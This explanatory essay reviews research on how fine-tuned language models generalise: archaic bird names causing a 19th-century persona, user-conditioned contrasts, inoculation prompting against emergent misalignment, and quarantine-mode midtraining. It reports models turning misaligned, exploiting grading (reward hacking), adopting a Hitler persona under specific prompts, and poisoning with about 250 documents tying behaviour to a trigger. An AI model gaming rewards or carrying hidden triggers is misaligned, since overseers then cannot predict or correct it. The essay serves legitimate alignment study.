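None of these studies labelled the tools or editing steps behind real documents. On the web, those tools and steps tend to vary with genre. The largest source in C4 is Google's patent site, which uses software to translate foreign patents into English. According to Dodge and colleagues, up to a little over a tenth of the site's patents in C4 may be translations, and many older patents went through scanning software that misreads words. A model that learned "patents.google.com" as a single style would have mixed the habits of patent lawyers with the errors of translation and scanning software.

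An experiment could separate the effects of writers' conventions from those of later processing. Suppose researchers collect letters and recipes whose writers use accents, and minutes of meetings whose writers omit them as a matter of house style. For each document, regardless of genre, they then choose at random which programs to run it through, such as one that strips accents or one that wraps lines at 72 characters.

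Random choice makes the labels as good as an intervention, unlike labels from real websites, where the people who pick the software also pick the writers.

The researchers would train one model without labels, one with a random code for each combination of genre and programs, and one with a label that names the genre and each program separately. Such a label would only record what had happened to the document, unlike a prompt that explains a behaviour to a model during fine-tuning. They would also leave some documents unlabelled and test the models on short and long extracts, in case the labels caused the problem that Higuchi and colleagues found.

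All three models might score equally well on general knowledge, so the useful tests would change one part of the label and keep the rest. If a letter's label no longer includes the accent-stripping program, "Zoe" should become "Zoë" and the text should still read like a letter. If the label for a set of minutes changes in the same way, "Zoe" should stay, because the writers chose that spelling.

A model could pass those tests by learning a separate style for each combination, so the researchers should also leave some combinations out of the training text. They could train on letters that had gone through either program alone, then ask for a letter that had gone through both. A model that had learned what each program does would write "Zoe" in lines of up to 72 characters, while a model that had learned only a style for each combination would have no such letters to copy and might ignore one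 of the programs or imitate recipes that had gone through both.

The hardest test would use a new genre, such as sermons, in which every training example had gone through the accent-stripping program. The sermons would not show whether their writers used accents. If asked for a sermon that had not gone through the program, a good model should be uncertain whether to write "Zoë" or "Zoe". It could reasonably lean towards "Zoë", since two of the three other genres use accents.

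## Do contrasting examples or stated causes change how a model generalises?

Fine-tuning an existing model on a small set of examples is a cheaper way to study such ambiguities than training new models on millions of documents, and it lets researchers decide exactly which features occur together. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird. Every answer was a name that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. Afterwards, on subjects unrelated to birds, the model behaved as if it were the 19th century. For example, it said that there were 38 US states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

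### What the bird names left open

Betley and colleagues consider three accounts of the assistant whose answers the model was learning to predict:

- It is an ordinary modern assistant.
- It belongs to the 19th century, whatever the subject.
- It belongs to the 19th century when someone asks about birds, and is modern otherwise.

The answers are strong evidence against the first account. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a 19th-century speaker would give one of these old names half the time and a modern assistant once in a thousand answers. The 19th-century speaker is then 500 times as likely to give one such answer, and 125 million times as likely to give three. But every answer is equally probable under the second and third accounts, so the answers are not evidence for one over the other.

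The choice between those two therefore came from the model's inductive bias. Betley and colleagues describe this bias as a prior that penalises complexity, and suggest that being old-fashioned on only one subject is the more complex behaviour. They also point out that GPT-4.1 was trained on text from many 19th-century speakers, but presumably from none who sounded 19th-century only when naming birds. They present this explanation as speculation after the fact, and have no general theory that predicts how broadly a model will generalise from a given set of examples.

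The names came from John James Audubon's *Birds of America*, and the dataset kept only those that have gone out of use, so none of the three accounts is correct. This selection imposed the pattern, and a model that had worked this out would have had no reason to change its answer about the number of states.

Lists of modern bird names served as a comparison, to check that short answers about birds were not enough to cause the effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that two much smaller models trained only on modern names gave 19th-century answers less than 5% of the time. They also report that the original effect was much weaker in an open model and not significant in Qwen3-8B, one of their two models.

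### Separating the user from the subject

Clarke and colleagues added a second possible cause for the archaic bird names. Every request that got an archaic name began with "Michael:", as if a user called Michael had sent it. The subject and the user always occurred together, so the archaic names could depend on either one.

They then added requests from "James" and "Alice" with the same wording, but the answers were names from Audubon's book that are still in use. These examples serve as contrasts because they keep the subject but leave out Michael. They then asked the models ten general questions, 20 times each, under different user names, and another language model judged whether each answer sounded like it came from the 19th century.

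After training on 600 archaic examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave Michael 19th-century answers 8.1% of the time. With 20,000 contrasts added, the figure was 71.9%, and Google's Gemma-3-4b-it reached 77.3%. The average for James and Alice stayed at or below 6.1%. Adding thousands of modern bird names therefore made the models more likely to give 19th-century answers, but only to Michael.

The larger training sets also took more training steps. As a control, the researchers trained Gemma for as many steps on 100 archaic examples and 20,500 contrasts, and got a rate of only 7.7%. But having fewer archaic examples could itself explain the low rate. A better comparison fixed the total at 5,000 examples, which kept the number of steps the same. Qwen3-8B's average rate was between 39% and 61% when 2% to 15% of the examples were archaic, but at most 4.9% when 60% or more were.

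The judge was lenient, so these rates overstate how often the models took on a complete persona. When a person checked 220 of the Gemma answers that the judge had counted, only 55.5% had a coherent 19th-century persona. Much of the rest contained only archaic or historical fragments. A stricter rater accepted fewer still. But the fragments also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the difference between users remains.

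The contrasts worked better the closer they were to the archaic examples. In most of these runs, 200 of the 5,000 examples were archaic.

| Contrasts | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4b-it |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names for the same birds | 60.1% | 74.3% |
| Names from the same book that are still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| Other modern bird names | 41.0% | 45.7% |
| Answers to unrelated instructions (separate runs) | At most 0.5% | At most 0.5% |

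The contrasts show that the assistant uses the old bird names only when Michael asks. They don't show whether he should get 19th-century answers on every subject or only old names for birds, because he never asked about anything else in training. The models often generalised to every subject, again because of their inductive bias. An example in which Michael asked how many states there are and the assistant said 50 would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. The contrasts also don't show why Michael gets old names. He might like them, or his requests might be answered from an old reference book.

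### A regression with two explanations

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Let B be the part of the old-fashioned style that the model attributes to bird questions, and M the part it attributes to Michael. B + M should equal 1 in the archaic examples, and B should equal 0 in the contrasts. With n archaic examples and m closely matched contrasts, the model chooses B and M to minimise

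n(1 − B − M)² + mB² + aB² + cM²

The last two terms are the penalties for changing the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. A network strongly represents the type of request and the format of the answer, so a small change in how it uses them is enough to alter the output. A user's name is a minor feature and needs a larger change for the same effect.

In the solution, B, M and the remainder that the model fails to fit sum to 1, in the ratio 1/(a + m) : 1/c : 1/n. The following calculation uses 600 archaic examples and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

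1. Without contrasts, the ratio is 1/50 : 1/1,500 : 1/600, or 60 : 2 : 5. Bird questions get 90% of the style and Michael gets 3%.
2. With 20,000 contrasts, the first term shrinks to 1/20,050 and the ratio becomes about 0.15 : 2 : 5. Bird questions now get 2% and Michael gets 28%.

The general test questions mention Michael but not birds, so only M affects the answers. Attributing the style to birds is the easiest way to fit the examples when there are no contrasts, but it would make 20,000 modern answers wrong when contrasts are included. The researchers assume only that the measured rate rises with M, so the 28% is not a prediction of that rate.

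The formula also shows why contrasts cannot replace archaic examples. Even with unlimited contrasts, M would not exceed 29% with 600 archaic examples, but it could reach 77% with 5,000.

The regression fails in other respects. For perfectly matched contrasts, it predicts that the rate peaks when half the examples are archaic, but Gemma's rate was highest at 8% and 15%. It also predicts that M stays near 3% without contrasts, however many archaic examples there are. But in a related experiment with lists of numbers, Gemma learned to treat Michael differently after training on about 50,000 marked examples and no contrasts. The regression also has no term for a change that affects every prompt, which is what GPT-4.1 seems to have learned from the original bird names. Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis, and it is most useful for explaining why contrasts help at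 all.

A test with images shows that the effect does not depend on language. The researchers further trained a small network that recognised handwritten digits, using digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The network could have learned to link the label 7 to the patch or to the digits from 0 to 4, so the researchers tested it on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch.

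After training on 500 patched digits, the network classified 9.8% of these test images as 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, it fell to 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the increase. Every run also had the same number of training steps.

### Stating a cause

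Matched contrasts are not always available. A developer may find it easier to say why the examples look as they do, for instance by asking for a bird's name "as Audubon gave it in 1838".

Jan Betley and a different group of co-authors had run a similar experiment in early 2025. They found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became misaligned on unrelated subjects, for example by promoting anti-human views, and they called this emergent misalignment. In one control, the user asked for the insecure code for teaching purposes, and the model did not become broadly misaligned in the same way. A natural reading is that the request gave an innocent reason for the code, so the examples were no longer evidence of a malicious assistant. But the user both asked for the flaw and had a good reason to want it, and the request alone might have been enough to prevent the broad misalignment.

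In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general method. During training, they add an instruction that accounts for an unwanted trait, then remove it when they use the model. In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When "You always speak in Spanish" came before each example, the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

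The instruction has to mention the trait. For insecure code, one effective prompt said that the model's code often had a subtle error. A similarly worded placebo that said only that users often asked for code did not prevent emergent misalignment.

The instruction can work even if it is false. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by three datasets, one of which contained only unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had read those tastes as a sign of ill will and that the instruction explained it away. If so, a false memo about the mailing system could work as well as a true one.

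A prompt's effect can also depend on what the model learned earlier. The researchers first taught a smaller model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals. "You are Bob" reduced the later use of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

### The explaining-away formula

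Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe inoculation prompting mathematically. They start from training that rewards preferred answers but penalises departures from the original model. If the rewarded traits are independent, the best model after training satisfies

log π\*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + Σᵢ (1/β) log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, and π\* is the probability after training. Each cᵢ scores how strongly the answer shows trait i, β sets the strength of the penalty, and K(x) does not depend on the answer. Each trait that raises the reward therefore adds its own term, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

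Now let P be a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait u, or otherwise explains it. It works as an inoculation if

log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ log c_u(x, y)

The left side is how much more likely the prompt alone makes the answer. If this accounts for the whole term for trait u, training has nothing left to add for that trait. Removing the prompt also removes its contribution.

Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time, a prompt raises this to 90%, and training continues until it reaches 99% (these numbers are invented).

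1. Without the prompt, training has to move the odds of Spanish from 1:99 to 99:1, which multiplies them by 9,801.
2. With the prompt, the odds start at 9:1, so training only has to multiply them by 11.
3. If that factor of 11 carries over when the prompt is gone, the odds become 11:99, and the model answers in Spanish 10% of the time.

Some of the trait therefore still generalises beyond the inoculation prompt unless the prompt produces the trait as often as the training examples do. A prompt that barely raises the probability of Spanish would do almost no good. Consistent with this, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites an earlier finding that prompts work better as inoculations when they elicit the trait more strongly.

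Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by giving Llama-3.1-8B five artificial traits, such as formality and a habit of bringing up goblins. They altered 5% of the examples in each of two training stages to teach each trait. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced the traits, though by different amounts. The assumption of independence holds only approximately, since inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it somewhat less likely to use capitals.

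### When the trait comes back

Much of what a model learns under a prompt may depend on that prompt, whereas the odds calculation assumes it has the same effect everywhere. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), training examples that could lead a model to identify as Hitler came with an instruction to answer as a well-known 20th-century person might. Without a system prompt, none of the resulting models identified as Hitler. With the original instruction, they did so 90% of the time, and slight paraphrases also produced high rates. But deleting just "well-known" or just "20th-century" eliminated the effect.

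Contrasting examples can strengthen this attachment. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that exploited the way a task was graded, always under a prompt that said only the grade mattered. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with normal answers under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the rate under the original prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the helpful-assistant prompt stayed at 4.5%. Under a new prompt that was worded like the original but did not mention grading, the rate was 9.5%.

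As with the bird names, the contrasts taught the model when to show the behaviour. That is harmless if the prompt never appears again, but developers cannot rule out every similar prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore also pairs normal answers with neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negated versions of the inoculation prompt. These pairs are meant to give the model examples of prompts that should not bring the trait back.

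A model's internal state may be a better guide than a prompt's wording to which prompts are risky. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a trait returned more often when a prompt put the model into an internal state like the one it had been in during training. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation from two behaviours in one family of models.

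*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the ordinary instruction with a learned label that no user can type. On tasks about exploiting a grading system, the label leaked less than other inoculation prompts. On another task, it acted as an instruction to be mean and made even some untrained models harass people.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a 120-billion-parameter model the explanation before the examples. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained it on invented documents about a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token. The documents said that AI systems may behave badly in this mode for research purposes, and that they behave normally outside it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the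 token.

| Prompt in the test | Risky advice | Misalignment on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| "Sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "Simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| "Quarantine mode", in ordinary words | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| No cue, model without the documents | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The documents more than halved both rates, but the word "quarantine" brought risky advice back to about the level of a model that had not been trained on them. Before the fine-tuning, these cues had almost no effect. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on the other tests. The midtraining was also unreliable. A 30-billion-parameter model showed no consistent benefit, a 550-billion-parameter model showed mixed results, and training on six times as many tokens of the documents gave worse results than the original amount.

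### A cause, or less to learn?

Tan and colleagues describe why inoculation works in two ways. One is that the prompt explains the trait away, as the pen in the speaker's mouth explained her odd "s". The other is that the prompt makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change during training. On the second view, the prompt only has to bring the model's predictions closer to the examples before training starts, and it need not convey anything about causes.

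Much of the evidence fits both views. On either one, a placebo should fail and a prompt that strongly elicits the trait should succeed. The formula can't be used to distinguish them either, because it measures only how far the prompt raises the probability of the trait, and both a good explanation and a bare command raise it.

The two views differ on what happens when the stated cause changes. A model that had learned "I give risky advice because I am in quarantine mode" should stop giving it when a prompt says the model is not in that mode. O'Brien and colleagues tested negated prompts on models they had trained by rewarding risky advice. The negated prompts often still produced misaligned behaviour, though this varied widely from run to run. For those models, the token apparently worked more as a cue than as a statement about the situation.

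Their controls point to a third possibility, that part of the benefit may come from tying any new behaviour to any distinctive context. Some models read documents in which the special mode made an AI relate every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or in which the mode changed nothing. These documents gave no reason for bad advice, yet the models that read them were also less misaligned than the baseline, by about 9 percentage points on risky advice and 13 on the other tests. Documents about unsafe behaviour generally worked better, which suggests that their meaning also matters.

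*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes another account, in which how far a behaviour spreads depends on how the persona evoked by the training context relates to the model's default persona. This could explain why an evil assistant's behaviour stays confined to that persona, even if the model has inferred nothing about who wrote the examples or why.

A fairer test would compare a true explanation with a command that raises the probability of the trait by the same amount. For the bird names, the explanation might be "These answers come from an 1838 book" and the command "Use old-fashioned names". If both prevented the 19th-century persona equally well, lower training pressure would be enough to account for the result. If the explanation worked better, or if the model went back to modern names when told that the book had been replaced, that would be evidence that the model had used the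 stated cause.

### From fine-tuned traits to conventions

Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, where a language model learns most conventions. Contrasts probably work there too, because their effect depends on which features occur together, and the same effect appeared in a small image classifier. A corpus in which only one company omits accents, while others keep them in similar letters, should help a model connect the omission with that company.

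It is less certain that the contrasts would be close enough. Pretraining text contains contrasts for almost everything, but most are poorly matched, and unrelated instructions had no effect in the bird experiment. A rival company's letters, for example, may be a useful contrast to a company's own letters even when a million recipes are not.

Rare patterns may also get lost. In the experiments with number lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 marked examples among 100,000 contrasts. It learned little with less than about one marked example per batch, the group of examples the network processes before each update. One company's letters would be far rarer than that in a pretraining corpus. But Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which about 250 documents were enough to tie a behaviour to a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters, however much other text there was. The two results come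 from different kinds of training, so neither gives a threshold for conventions.

Stated causes depend even more on what the model has already learned. GPT-4.1 had learned what "Spanish" means before its fine-tuning began. In the midtraining study, the quarantine prompt had no effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. During pretraining, a model may encounter the company's letters before it has learned what old mailing systems do to accents. The explanation also rarely appears next to the pattern, whereas an inoculation prompt comes immediately before every example.

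The traits in these experiments are also unlike most conventions. Researchers chose them because they are easy to notice and absent from the original model. A switch to Spanish changes much of the text the model is trained to predict, while a missing accent changes only one character in a whole letter.

These experiments tested whether a model would confine a behaviour to the right user or prompt, not whether it could distinguish a convention from a constraint. A model that wrote "Zoe" only for the company with the old mailing system would pass such a test but could still be wrong about whether the staff wanted the accent.
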